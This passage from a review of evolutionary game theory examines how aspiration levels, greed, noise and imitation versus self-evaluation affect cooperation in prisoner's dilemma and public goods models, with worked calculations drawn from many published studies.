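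Noise can also cause sudden jumps in the level of cooperation. In one example, players are satisfied when both cooperate or both defect, but not when one cooperates and the other defects. Without noise, a population that starts with fewer than a third cooperating goes to full defection, and one that starts with more than two thirds goes to full cooperation. Populations that start in between end up with half cooperating because everyone is dissatisfied. As noise increases, the two outer states gradually move toward one half, until at a noise level of about 0.18 they vanish and the population jumps to one half.

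### Small-world networks

Players with a few fixed neighbours fall between the pair and the large population. Chen and Wang studied such players in 2008 on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few random ones connect distant players. They found that intermediate aspirations promote cooperation best and that cooperation swings back and forth when aspirations are large.

The balance for a well-mixed population has no peak of this kind, so the local links probably matter. A short calculation suggests how. Suppose everyone has k neighbours, the payoffs are the simplified ones (R = 1, T = b, P = S = 0), and a player needs A per neighbour to be satisfied. If everyone is satisfied, each cooperator has at least kA cooperating neighbours and each defector has at least kA/b. Each cooperator is a neighbour of k players, so the average player has kx cooperating neighbours. Together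 these give

x ≥ xA + (1 − x)A/b

With b = 1.2, a fully satisfied population must have at least 26% cooperators at an aspiration of A = 0.3, 56% at A = 0.6 and 77% at A = 0.8. Players keep switching until all are satisfied, so a higher aspiration prevents the population from settling at lower levels of cooperation. But it also makes a fully satisfied population harder to reach by undirected switching. If the players never reach one, they keep switching and cooperation stays near one half. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' lattice model, in which too high an aspiration lowered cooperation among switching players to about one half.

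It also shows the limits of the weak-selection result. Cooperators can form a majority on a network, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if satisfied players reliably keep their strategies.

*Cooperation in Networked Prisoner's Dilemma with Individual Learning Feedback*, by Chen, Fu and Wang, studies a related model with 2,000 greedy players on small-world networks and payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player aspires to 3 per neighbour, which is what it would get if everyone cooperated. A player who falls short switches strategy with a probability proportional to its shortfall. Cooperation settles at 2/7, or about 29%, so the players don't reach the full cooperation that would satisfy them all and end the switching.

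Defectors are easier to satisfy at this aspiration level. A defector averages 3 per neighbour once half of its neighbours cooperate, while a cooperator averages 3 only if all of them do. Chen and colleagues derived the figure of 2/7 by treating the network as well mixed, and their simulations agreed closely with it. Faster learning makes no difference, because it speeds up switching equally in both directions.

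At 29% cooperation, the average payoff is about 1.8, compared with 1 when everyone defects. The same calculation gives about 17% cooperation at an aspiration of 2 and 39% at an aspiration of 5, so greedier players again cooperate more.

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in players who also care about what their neighbours earn from them. If players give those earnings a weight of h and their own payoff a weight of 1 − h, cooperation settles at 2/(7 − 10h). It reaches one half at h = 0.3 and becomes universal at h = 0.5.

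### When dissatisfied players cooperate

Under win-stay-lose-shift, a dissatisfied player's next move depends on its current strategy. Lim and Wittek looked for alternatives by listing all 16 rules that determine a player's next move from its current strategy and whether it is satisfied. They kept the rules that make a player act differently when satisfied than when dissatisfied, and that make a satisfied player defect, since it can then avoid the cost of cooperating and still meet its aspiration.

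The only rule that meets both requirements is to defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied. When few players cooperate, payoffs are low, so dissatisfied players start cooperating. As cooperation spreads, payoffs rise, and satisfied players go back to defecting.

With a benefit of 1 and a cost of ρ, cooperators become the majority if

A > (1 − ρ)/2

When exactly half the players cooperate, cooperation keeps rising if the average payoff is below the players' aspiration. Lim and Wittek derived this condition for weak selection, but it also held in their calculations at a selection intensity of 100. At that intensity, with a cost of 0.1, cooperation settles at about 84% for an aspiration of 0.8 and about 26% for an aspiration of 0.2.

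So greed increases cooperation, contrary to the standard claim, and raises everyone's payoff. A higher cost of cooperating also increases cooperation, because it leaves players less satisfied. But these results follow almost directly from the rule that dissatisfied players cooperate. Lim and Wittek defend this rule as psychologically intuitive, arguing that people take on a costly social action only when they are in need. People in need might just as easily become less generous. The reverse rule, under which satisfied players cooperate and dissatisfied players defect, also makes behaviour depend on satisfaction, and it fails only the requirement that satisfied players save the cost of cooperating.

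### The ceiling on copying, and how self-evaluation exceeds it

Foster and colleagues directly compared the two families of rules in public goods games where some players contribute more than others. Their result that cooperation among well-mixed imitators cannot exceed 50% requires every defector to earn more than every cooperator. The copying rule must also have no built-in preference for either strategy, and if everyone earned the same, having more cooperators now must never lead to fewer in the next step.

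The requirement about earnings still holds when contributions are unequal, because even the smallest contributor has contributed something and so earns less than every non-contributor. It can fail on a lattice, where a cooperator inside a cluster may earn more than a defector outside it.

Self-evaluating players can exceed the ceiling because they respond only to their own payoffs. When the multiplier r is greater than the number of players N, contributing raises a player's own payoff, so the player is more satisfied while contributing and keeps that strategy for longer. Non-contributors earn even more, but this doesn't affect the player's decision to stay or switch.

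Foster and colleagues calculated long-run cooperation under self-evaluation for 280,000 combinations of parameters, all in small groups. When r was above N, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations. The other 10% are probably those with zero sensitivity to payoffs, which was one of the ten values they tested and makes cooperation exactly one half. When r was below N, cooperation never exceeded one half. For two players, Zhou and colleagues' condition gives the same threshold. If cooperating means contributing 1, the payoffs are R = r − 1, S = r/2 − 1, T = r/2 and P = 0, so their condition, R + S > T + P, simplifies to r > 2.

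When r is above N, self-evaluating players find the profitable strategy that imitators miss, and cooperation rises above one half. This result has limited relevance to social dilemmas, because contributing is then in everyone's own interest. In a true public goods dilemma, cooperation stays below one half among both self-evaluating players and imitators.

When r is above N, cooperation first rises with the aspiration level and then falls back towards one half. A low aspiration leaves non-contributors satisfied, so they have little reason to switch. An aspiration above even the contributors' payoffs leaves everyone dissatisfied, so players switch equally often in both directions. Very high aspirations therefore move cooperation towards one half, raising it where defection is advantageous and lowering it where cooperation is.

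The advantage over copying also shrinks in larger groups. With r at 1.3 times N, self-evaluation kept cooperation above one half in all the groups Foster and colleagues simulated, but only slightly with 100 players. In a group that large, one player's contribution is a tiny part of the pot, so it probably has little influence on whether that player is satisfied. When players instead compared their payoff with what the other strategy would have earned them, cooperation stayed clearly above one half at every group size.

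## What happens when aspirations follow a player's own past payoffs?

In most of the models so far, the modeller sets a fixed aspiration level. If players instead learn their aspirations from experience, repeated disappointment lowers what they expect, so no player's aspirations stay out of reach forever. But success raises expectations, and a prosperous population can become intolerant of small losses. Whether cooperation survives depends on how quickly aspirations change and how players respond when they are dissatisfied.

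### Greed as a position between the worst and best remembered payoffs

In *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals*, Roca and Helbing (2011) found that moderate greed favours cooperation. Players in their model switch strategy, move elsewhere, or do both when dissatisfied, and they don't imitate anyone.

Xia, Meloni and Moreno (2012), in *Effects of environment knowledge on agglomeration and cooperation*, restate the model's equations and rebuild it with 5,000 players on a half-empty lattice of 100 by 100 sites. Each player has up to eight neighbours and takes part in a public goods game centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. The aspiration level is

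aspiration = α × (best remembered payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst remembered payoff)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the player's greediness. Apart from a little noise, a player is satisfied if its payoff is at least a fraction α of the way up from its worst memory to its best. With a worst of 0 and a best of 20, a player with α = 0.3 wants 6 and one with α = 0.9 wants 18.

Each round, a player's remembered best and worst payoffs both move 1% of the way toward the latest payoff, unless that payoff sets a new record and replaces one of them. A player whose payoff falls short of its aspiration switches strategy with probability tanh(shortfall/8), which rises from 0 toward 1 as the shortfall grows. It also moves, with the same probability but in a separate draw, to a random empty site within a range of 10.

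The simulations start with defectors only, and noise produces the first cooperators. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 of the 5,000 players switch to cooperation in the first round. These players don't necessarily lose by contributing. Xia and colleagues use r = 5, so a contributor gets back 5/n of the unit it puts in, where n is the group size. It breaks even in a group of five, the average size on a half-empty lattice, and gets back more than it put in when the group is smaller.

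The dilemma appears as clusters fill up. In a solid block of cooperators, each player plays nine games in groups of nine and earns 36 in total. A single defector inside the block would earn 40. Xia and colleagues point out that the densest groups offer both the highest rewards for cooperating and the strongest temptation to free-ride.

Some greed can help cooperation because it makes dissatisfied defectors more likely to switch strategy or move. Suppose a defector once earned 10 from cooperating neighbours but now earns 0 because they have left or started defecting too. If α is 0.3 and the lowest payoff it remembers is 0, it aspires to 3, so each round it has a 36% chance of switching to cooperation and a 36% chance of moving. If α is 0, its payoff meets its aspiration, and it changes only through noise. Cooperators in a solid block earn steady payoffs and have little reason to change.

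Too much greed also makes cooperators more likely to defect. Suppose a cooperator has earned 36 for so long that its best and worst remembered payoffs are both close to 36. A neighbor then defects, cutting the cooperator's payoff to 32.7. In the first round, this payoff falls short of the cooperator's aspiration by 3.3, whatever the value of α. From the next round on, 32.7 is the worst remembered payoff, and the shortfall is α × 3.3. The cooperator then has a 12% chance per round of defecting if α = 0.3, but a 36% chance if α = 0.9. Each cooperator who defects or leaves reduces other players' payoffs, so in a greedy population one defection or departure can easily set off others.

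Roca and Helbing also found that increasing greed raises individual payoffs at first but later causes cooperation and social ties to break down. This is probably because greedy players do well among moderate ones. They leave poor locations sooner and are more likely to try defecting inside a cluster, where their neighbours tolerate the loss for a while. Once most players are greedy, few tolerate such losses, and the clusters that made greed profitable break up.

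In a Phys.org article, *Cooperation vs. Competition* (2011), Roca argued that the decision rule is the key factor, and that cooperation is "quite difficult to explain if people are strong optimizers or imitators". He added that a model can only show what follows from its assumptions, so experiments are needed to find out which rule people use.

### When players know what their neighbours earn

Xia and colleagues tested Roca's contrast between self-reference and imitation by adding information about neighbours at different points in the model. Under the original rules, with α = 0.3 and r = 5, cooperation rose from zero to about 70%. The table shows how each change affected cooperation.

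| What changes | Cooperation compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Aspirations use the best and worst memories in the whole neighbourhood | About the same |
| Aspirations use the neighbourhood's average best and average worst | About the same |
| A player's lead over its neighbours' average payoff must meet its aspiration | Much lower, with constant moving |
| The lead must cover the difference between the player's aspiration and the neighbourhood's average one | Lower still, with little moving |
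| Dissatisfied players either stay and switch, or move and choose a strategy at random | About the same |
| As in the previous row, but those who move copy the highest earner at the new site | Higher |

Xia and colleagues take the fall in the third row as evidence that excessive competition can break up large societies. But under their rule, beating the neighbours isn't enough to satisfy a player, because the rule subtracts both the neighbours' average payoff and the full aspiration. When everyone in a group earns the same, no one has a lead, so any positive aspiration leaves them all dissatisfied, however much they earn. This is true even of a block of cooperators who all earn 36.

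The fourth row is better evidence against competition itself. A uniform group is content because nobody is ahead or behind and all have similar aspirations, but this is as true of defectors as of cooperators. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour earns less than the defector and is likely to be dissatisfied. Players generally end up satisfied, but hardly any cooperate.

Comparing oneself with neighbours harms cooperation less when players only want to match them. In the win-stay-lose-shift model of Amaral and colleagues, players aspire to be as wealthy as their average neighbour, and cooperators coexist with defectors at every level of temptation.

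In the last row of the table, imitation helps dissatisfied players to cooperate. Cooperators formed very large groups, almost a single connected one, and few players still moved. Cooperation reached a considerable level even with a low r and high greed.

A worked example suggests why. Suppose a player arrives at the straight edge of a large block of cooperators, where it has three neighbours. If it defects, it earns 16.6. The middle neighbour earns 24.6, even with a defector beside it, because it plays more games and most of its partners cooperate. The newcomer would therefore see cooperators earning more than it could at the edge, and copy them. Once it cooperates, it earns only slightly less, 16, while the middle neighbour's payoff rises to 28.

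The timing of imitation also matters. A player copies others only when it arrives somewhere new, so a settled cooperator never compares itself with a neighboring defector, though it might under win-stay-lose-learn. The rule could still spread defection if a newcomer landed beside a defector deep inside a cluster of cooperators, because that defector would be the top earner and the newcomer would copy it.

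### A lucky run into lasting cooperation

In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied two players who meet repeatedly and learn by reinforcement. Each cooperates with some probability. A payoff above the aspiration level makes a player more likely to repeat what it just did, and a payoff below that level makes the player less likely to do so. The size of the change in probability depends on how far the payoff is from the aspiration level and on a learning rate, l.

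Izquierdo and colleagues replicated this model for fixed aspirations. Their main example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and an aspiration of 2. The rules then simplify, for two players who start with the same probability of cooperating, p:

- If both players do the same thing, p rises by l/2 of its distance from 1. Mutual cooperation encourages cooperation, and mutual defection discourages defection.
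- If they do different things, p falls by a fraction l for both. The cooperator regrets cooperating and the defector enjoys defecting.

The gains and losses balance on average when (1 − p)² = 3p², which gives p = 0.37. Izquierdo and colleagues found that the pair moves toward this level from almost any starting point. Each player then earns about 1.7 on average, less than either wants.

The only lasting escape is a lucky run in which the players keep making the same choice. As p approaches 1, more of such a run is mutual cooperation, which satisfies both players and strengthens the habit. Macy and Flache called this route stochastic collusion. With l = 0.5, a pair at p = 0.9 has a 44% chance of never defecting again.

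How long the players must wait depends heavily on the learning rate, l. A run of seven matching rounds lifts p from 0.37 to above 0.9 when l = 0.5, but it takes 59 rounds when l = 1/16. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, the fast learners were almost certain to be cooperating after 512 rounds, while p for the slow learners was still around 0.37 after two million. In theory both pairs end up cooperating for ever, but this has little practical meaning for the slow pair.

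The aspiration level determines which outcomes can become permanent habits:

| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Any of them, depending on chance and the starting point |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Either one |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 3 | None | No permanent habit |

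The favourable range, which Macy and Flache described as narrow, is the same as for the Pavlov rule, from P to R. Below it, players can settle for mutual defection. At an aspiration of 0.5 and l = 0.5, a pair that starts with a 90% chance of cooperating still has about a 30% chance of ending in permanent defection. Above the range, mutual cooperation disappoints both players, but they don't defect all the time. At an aspiration of 3.5, the same balance calculation for slow learners gives about 43% cooperation. This is slightly higher than the 37% at which players with an aspiration of 2 may stay stuck for a long time.

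When Izquierdo and colleagues let players occasionally choose the wrong action, cooperation was no longer permanent, even inside the favourable range. Fast learners kept returning to it after each accidental defection, but slower learners usually took a long time to recover. At an aspiration of 0.5, where either mutual cooperation or mutual defection can become a habit, rare mistakes eventually favour mutual defection. This is because one accidental defection is enough to upset a cooperating pair, while one accidental cooperation between defectors strengthens their habit of defecting. The cooperator gets 0, which is below the aspiration, and the defector gets 4, which is above it.

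Researchers have since extended the same learning model from pairs to networks. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that the network helps cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is large compared with the number of neighbours.

Macy and Flache also let aspirations adapt to experience. This made cooperation less stable and defection more stable, rather than moving aspirations into the favourable range. The reinforcement rule explains both effects. After a long period of mutual defection, the aspiration falls to about 1, and a payoff of 1 no longer gives players a reason to try anything else. The aspiration approaches 3 after a long period of mutual cooperation, so further cooperation hardly strengthens the habit. At an aspiration of 2.9, another round of mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating by only 3% as much as the strongest possible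 stimulus would, compared with 50% at an aspiration of 2. Being exploited still has the full effect, so a single defection can undo the habit.

### Why slowly changing aspirations can favour cooperation

*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) proves that two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate most of the time in the long run if their aspirations move slowly enough toward their own recent payoffs and small random shocks to those aspirations are rare enough. In the model, each player repeats its last action unless the payoff fell short of its aspiration. If it did, the player may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall.

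For example, take the same payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and suppose both players defect and aspire to 1, with aspirations closing 1% of the gap to the latest payoff each round. A shock raises one player's aspiration to 1.1, and that player tries cooperating. It earns 0, which lowers its aspiration only to about 1.09. Its partner earns 4, so the partner's aspiration rises to 1.03. When the first player goes back to defecting, both earn 1 but now aspire to slightly more. They may eventually switch to cooperating in the same round, and then each earns 3 and is satisfied.

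Cooperation is much harder to leave. Suppose two players have cooperated long enough to aspire to 3, and a shock raises one player's aspiration. That player defects and earns 4, while its partner earns 0. The partner soon defects in response, and both then earn 1. Because this is two points below their aspirations, they keep switching actions until they both cooperate again. Their aspirations fall so slowly that they would still aspire to 2.8 after ten rounds of mutual defection. If aspirations instead closed half the gap each round, they would fall to 1.06 after five rounds, and the players would be nearly content with defecting.

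So the players need to remember high payoffs for longer than it takes to regain them. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Macy and Flache. Their players change habits gradually, and slow learners can need dozens of lucky rounds to restore cooperation. By then, an adapting aspiration may have fallen. Izquierdo and colleagues also point out that the economists' theorems assume inertia, a bias toward repeating the most recent action. Macy and Flache's model has no inertia, so the theorems don't apply to it.

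Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, kept each player's aspiration constant but required it to equal that player's long-run average payoff. This condition alone doesn't single out cooperation. Several long-run outcomes can satisfy it, because a player who expects little may also get little.

### Firms that aspire to the average profit

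In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Dixon (2000) let aspirations depend on what everyone earns. The model economy has very many separate markets, each with its own pair of firms that compete repeatedly. Investors won't tolerate below-average profits forever, so in the long run each firm aspires to at least the economy's average profit. A firm that meets its aspiration keeps its strategy, and one that doesn't tries another. Dixon proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the firms in every market end up colluding, which for them is cooperation.

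The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Suppose two colluding firms earn 2 each, two competing firms earn 1 each, and a firm that undercuts a colluding rival earns 3 while the rival gets 0. The average profit then lies between 1 and 2. Colluding pairs earn at least the average, so they never change. Two competing firms earn less than the average once any other market does better, so both experiment. If they choose at random, a quarter of such markets turn to collusion each round. When one firm undercuts the other, the undercut firm experiments, so this doesn't last. The number of colluding markets can therefore only grow or stay the same.

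Dixon's theorem needs four conditions, and each excludes a particular way for collusion to fail.

**The two firms must earn the highest joint profit when they earn equal amounts.** This fails if undercutting pays 6, because one firm undercutting the other yields an average of 3, more than the 2 from collusion. With random experiments, the economy never settles. In the long run 12.5% of markets collude, 50% have one firm undercutting the other and 37.5% have two competing firms. (Dixon's text gives the last two figures the other way round, but only this order produces the stated average profit of 2.125.)

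**In the long run, aspirations must be at least the average profit and no more than the profit from collusion.** Dixon notes that the result would fail if firms aspired to the highest profit that any firm had ever earned. In a prisoner's dilemma this is the profit from undercutting, so, as is usual with greed, no arrangement can satisfy both firms.

**For the result to hold, an experimenting firm must have some minimum chance of trying each strategy.** If it always chose the best reply to its rival, it would always compete, and the only colluding markets would be those that colluded from the start. But any chance of choosing each other strategy, however small, restores the result.

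**Some markets must collude at some point.** If being undercut causes a large enough loss, markets where one firm undercuts the other pull the average profit down to 1 or less. Two competing firms are then content with a profit of 1, and an economy with no collusion can end up with competition in every market. Even a small share of colluding markets prevents this, because the average profit eventually rises above 1.

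The firms must also be similar. Suppose one firm in each market is inefficient and always earns 0.5 less than its rival would. If all markets colluded, the average profit would be 1.75 and the inefficient firms would earn 1.5, so they would start experimenting. Dixon restores collusion by letting them aspire to 0.5 below the average. All markets then end up colluding from most starting points, though an economy that begins with low enough profits can keep a share of competing markets permanently.

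Dixon also simulated firms that choose among 21 levels of output, where a higher total output lowers the price. Average profit rose to the collusive level of 0.125 per firm, but it fell sharply at times along the way. Whenever the average passed what firms in one kind of market were earning, all of those firms began experimenting at once, and most did worse at first. Progress was also slow, since two firms choosing at random had only a 1 in 441 chance of picking the collusive pair of outputs.

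In a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo that Dixon cites, firms instead imitate their competitors within a single market, and collusion disappears. At any price above cost, the firm that produces more earns more, so copying the top earner raises output until the market is fully competitive. Dixon's firms may copy too, but they compare their profits with the average across the economy, so they give up aggressive strategies that earn less than that average, even if those strategies beat the rival in their own market.

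Full cooperation requires permanent pairs. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, by Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), has a similar shared aspiration based on what the population earns, but players meet a new random partner each round. If players respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a constant share of the population cooperates in the long run.

Cooperation stays partial because two satisfied cooperators don't stay paired, and either may meet a defector in the next round. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration equals the average payoff, and the probability of switching is proportional to the shortfall. Only players who met a defector then fall short, and the cooperators among them fall short by more, so they switch more often. Switches to and from cooperation balance when about 31% of players cooperate. The average payoff is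 then 1.8, compared with 1 if everyone defected.

### Rising aspirations among imitators on a lattice

The harm from high payoffs is clearest when players imitate. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, took the lattice model of Liu and colleagues and changed only the aspirations. All players start with the same aspiration, and each player's aspiration then moves 1% of the way toward their latest payoff every round. The table compares the long-run share of cooperators under these changing aspirations and under fixed ones, when half the players start as cooperators. The aspirations here apply to a player's total payoff from four neighbours, so 1.6 corresponds to A = 0.4 in the earlier model.

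| Starting aspiration | Temptation b | Fixed aspirations | Learned aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | About 0.7 | Almost 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.7 | Low | Above 0.2 |
| 2.4 | 1.1 | Near 1 | Almost 0 |

Learned aspirations destroy cooperation in the middle range, where fixed aspirations supported it best. They also reverse the effect of temptation when the starting aspiration is 1.6, since cooperators then survive only if b is at least 1.6.

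With b = 1.2, cooperation spreads at first. Surviving cooperators have formed small clusters after about 10 rounds, and they occupy most of the lattice by round 100. But a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 4 every round, so its aspiration keeps climbing toward 4. If its aspiration started at 1.6, it passes 3 after about 87 rounds. From then on, a single defecting neighbour would make the cooperator dissatisfied by reducing its payoff to 3. By round 200, cooperation is collapsing across the lattice, because learned aspirations have made moderate players greedy and greedy imitators on this lattice defect.

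The collapse requires falling payoffs as well as high aspirations. If a player's payoff never changes, its aspiration approaches that payoff from below, so the player stays content. Shi and colleagues traced the falling payoffs to players with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours. Such a player earns 1 by cooperating or 1.2 by defecting, both less than 1.6, so it keeps switching between the two. This makes its neighbours' payoffs fluctuate. For example, a defecting neighbour otherwise surrounded by cooperators earns 4.8 when the player cooperates and 3.6 when it defects. The neighbour's aspiration eventually passes 3.6, so it becomes dissatisfied in the rounds with the lower payoff and starts switching too. The switching then spreads from neighbour to neighbour, all of whom by now aspire to nearly 4.

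When b is at least 1.6, the process does not start. A player with one cooperating neighbour earns b by defecting, which satisfies it, so it stops switching. The payoffs around it then settle, and the lattice freezes with some cooperators remaining. A stronger temptation helps cooperators here because it satisfies some defectors. The low-aspiration case is also stable because hardly anyone switches after the first few rounds.

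Very few disturbances are enough to eliminate cooperation when b = 1.2 and the starting aspiration is 1.6. Shi and colleagues varied the initial share of cooperators, with 100 runs for each value. Cooperators had some chance of surviving only if their initial share was above 95%, and were sure to survive only if it was above 99%. Below 95%, the lattice almost certainly contained at least one player with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour.

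Aspirations in this lattice model adjust as slowly as in the example for Karandikar and colleagues' two-player model, but here cooperation does not recover. In both models, a long period of cooperation raises aspirations until one defection leaves everyone it affects dissatisfied. The pair returns to cooperation because two dissatisfied defectors can both try cooperating. On the lattice, a dissatisfied defector can only copy a neighbour, and after the collapse almost all the neighbours defect.

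## What if players differ in their aspirations or in how they update?

Most of the models discussed so far give all players the same initial aspiration and the same update rule. If players differ, the effect of greed also depends on who is greedy. High aspirations can help cooperation when defectors hold them, but they harm it when cooperators do.

### Demanding defectors and modest cooperators

Suppose that cooperators have aspiration level αC and defectors αD, and that a player's aspiration level changes as soon as it switches strategy. Raising αD makes defectors less satisfied, so they give up defecting more readily. Lowering αC makes cooperators more satisfied, so they keep cooperating. Cooperation therefore gains when defectors have higher aspirations than cooperators.

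Zhou and colleagues worked out how large the gap must be for self-evaluating players under weak selection. Cooperation is the more common strategy in the long run if

R + S > T + P − 2(αD − αC)

This condition holds on every network, for the same reason as the condition for aspirations that don't depend on strategy. The only change is that satisfaction now depends on each strategy's average payoff minus that strategy's own aspiration. The average payoff is (R + S)/2 for cooperators and (T + P)/2 for defectors. The more satisfying strategy becomes the more common one.

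If a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, the condition reduces to αD − αC > c. A defector earns c more than a cooperator with the same neighbours, so it is less satisfied than the cooperator only if its aspiration is higher by more than c.

The table shows the long-run result in a large well-mixed population with b = 3, c = 1 and a selection intensity of 1, which is no longer weak.

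| Cooperators aspire to | Defectors aspire to | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 58% |
| 3 | 1 | 34% |

Raising everyone's aspiration from 1 to 3 increases cooperation a little but leaves it below one half. Raising only the defectors' aspiration gives cooperators a majority, which can't happen in this game when all players share the same aspiration. Raising only the cooperators' aspiration reduces cooperation. When the two aspirations differ by exactly 1, both strategies fall equally short of their aspirations, so cooperation settles at one half at any selection intensity.

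### The gap that imitators need

*Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* gives the corresponding condition for dissatisfied players who imitate. The less satisfied a player is, the more likely it is to copy a neighbour, and it picks neighbours with higher payoffs slightly more often. If each player has k neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation when

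αD − αC + 2b/k > 3c

A lone cooperator is then more likely than chance to take over a population of defectors, and a lone defector is less likely than chance to take over a population of cooperators.

The condition is easier to understand in another form:

(αD − αC − c) + 2(b/k − c) > 0

The first bracket is the self-evaluators' condition and concerns who revises their strategy. The second concerns whom they copy, and matches the rule b/c > k, which Ohtsuki and colleagues derived in 2006 for players who always copy a neighbour when their turn comes. Defectors' higher payoffs therefore help them in two ways, by keeping them satisfied and by making others copy them. The gap in aspirations works against only the first of these advantages.

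With b = 5 and c = 1, αD must exceed αC by more than the following amounts:

| Neighbours per player | If dissatisfied players imitate | If they self-evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Everyone (well-mixed) | 3 | 1 |

With two neighbours each, imitators can sustain cooperation even if cooperators have somewhat higher aspirations than defectors. More neighbours make cooperation harder for imitators, because clustered cooperators then have a smaller share of their interactions with one another. In a well-mixed population, the benefit b has no effect, and only the gap in aspirations can offset the cost. Imitators need a smaller gap than self-evaluators if b/c is greater than k, and a larger one otherwise.

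### Why would defectors aspire to more?

Players may differ in their aspirations because defectors can earn more than cooperators. If players aspire to the best payoff their current strategy can bring, defectors aspire to the benefit b, and cooperators to b − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. For imitators on a network where each player has k neighbours, cooperation then requires b/c > k, compared with b/c > 1.5k if everyone has the same aspiration. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost instead of six.

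In a well-mixed population, however, a gap of c isn't enough. Self-evaluating players end up with cooperation at exactly one half, and imitators need a gap three times as large.

Aspiring to other payoffs can produce a larger gap. If players aspire to the best payoff for their strategy, the gap is T − R, or payoff greed. Cooperators form a majority among self-evaluators when the gap is larger than the average of payoff greed and payoff fear, which here happens whenever payoff greed is larger than payoff fear. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gap is 2 and must exceed 1.5. In this case, a higher temptation to defect helps cooperation because it makes defectors harder to satisfy.

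Higher aspirations among defectors help cooperation in these results only because a player's aspiration changes as soon as their strategy does. If players instead learn their aspirations from past payoffs, a successful defector who tries cooperating still expects a defector's payoff, so they are likely to be disappointed and switch back.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Cooperation Dynamics with Mixed Strategy Updating*, also tie players' thresholds to the best payoff of their strategy. At each update in their well-mixed model, a player uses a form of win-stay-lose-learn with probability β and self-evaluation otherwise. The threshold for imitating is (1 − φ) times the strategy's best payoff, where φ measures how undemanding the player is; the paper calls undemanding players "super-rational". With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and φ = 0.25, the threshold is 2.25 for cooperators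 and 3 for defectors, so defectors are more demanding even though φ is the same.

In the extreme case, cooperators are content with a payoff of 1, the lowest they can get, while defectors want 4. Imitation can then turn defectors into cooperators but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues prove that under weak selection cooperators form a majority, and that defectors do if they are the undemanding players instead. If selection is so weak that payoffs hardly matter, balancing the switches between strategies in a large population gives about 62% cooperators at β = 0.5 and 90% at β = 0.9.

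This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since exploited cooperators never reconsider through imitation. *Evolutionary cooperation dynamics of combining imitation* mixes ordinary imitation with the threshold rule and also finds that undemanding cooperators promote cooperation while undemanding defectors inhibit it, including in simulations of structured populations.

In Wang and colleagues' model, players have a separate aspiration for the self-evaluation step, which is the same for cooperators and defectors. Under stronger selection, raising this aspiration lowers cooperation when cooperators are undemanding and defectors are demanding, and raises cooperation in the opposite case. This is probably because high aspirations make players switch often in both directions, which weakens the effect of one-way imitation.

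### Copying the most successful neighbour

Aspiration has a different meaning in Wang and Perc (2010), *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, and Perc and Wang (2010), *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*. In both papers it is a parameter, here called u, that controls whom a player copies rather than when the player is satisfied.

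A player first picks a neighbour as its model, with probability proportional to exp(u × neighbour's payoff). It then copies the model with a probability given by the Fermi function with K = 0.1. If one of four neighbours earns 3 and the others earn nothing, a player picks the high earner 25% of the time at u = 0, 41% at u = 0.25 and 87% at u = 1.

The payoffs are R = 1, T = 1 + r, S = −r and P = 0, where r is the cost of cooperating, c, divided by the net benefit, b − c. When players on a square lattice choose whom to copy at random, cooperators die out once r reaches 0.022. Wang and Perc found that this threshold rises towards 0.35 as all players become more selective. Cooperation is harder to sustain when players favour copying poor performers (negative u).

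Perc and Wang divided the population into selective players, who use u to choose role models, and players who choose them at random. At r = 0.02, cooperation rose from 0.18 with no selective players to a maximum of 0.87 with u = 1 and about half the players selective. The critical ratio rose from 0.022 to 0.31.

Most of this improvement comes from selectivity. Perc and Wang describe the additional gain from adjusting the share of selective players as minor. At u = 0.25, cooperation does best if everyone is selective. On random regular and small-world networks with u = 1, the best share is closer to 60% and the peak is less pronounced. The title's claim that heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation therefore holds mainly for strong selectivity, and even there a mixed population does only modestly better than a uniformly selective one.

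Selectivity also reverses the effect of noise. Cooperators survive best at an intermediate noise level when players choose at random, as Szabó and colleagues had found, but worst when players are strongly selective.

### The early fall and the recovery

Selective copying makes cooperation fall faster at first, but can then help it recover. In Wang and Perc's simulations with r = 0.03, cooperators died out when players chose whom to copy at random. When everyone was selective with u = 4, cooperation fell from 50% to just over 20%, then rose to more than 80%.

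Shigaki and colleagues' players, who always copy the highest earner, go through the same two stages. Wang and Perc explain the shift between them as negative feedback. Selective players often copy defectors at first, but this leaves fewer cooperators to exploit, so defectors earn less. The remaining clusters of cooperators then expand, because the highest earner near the edge of a cluster is usually another cooperator.

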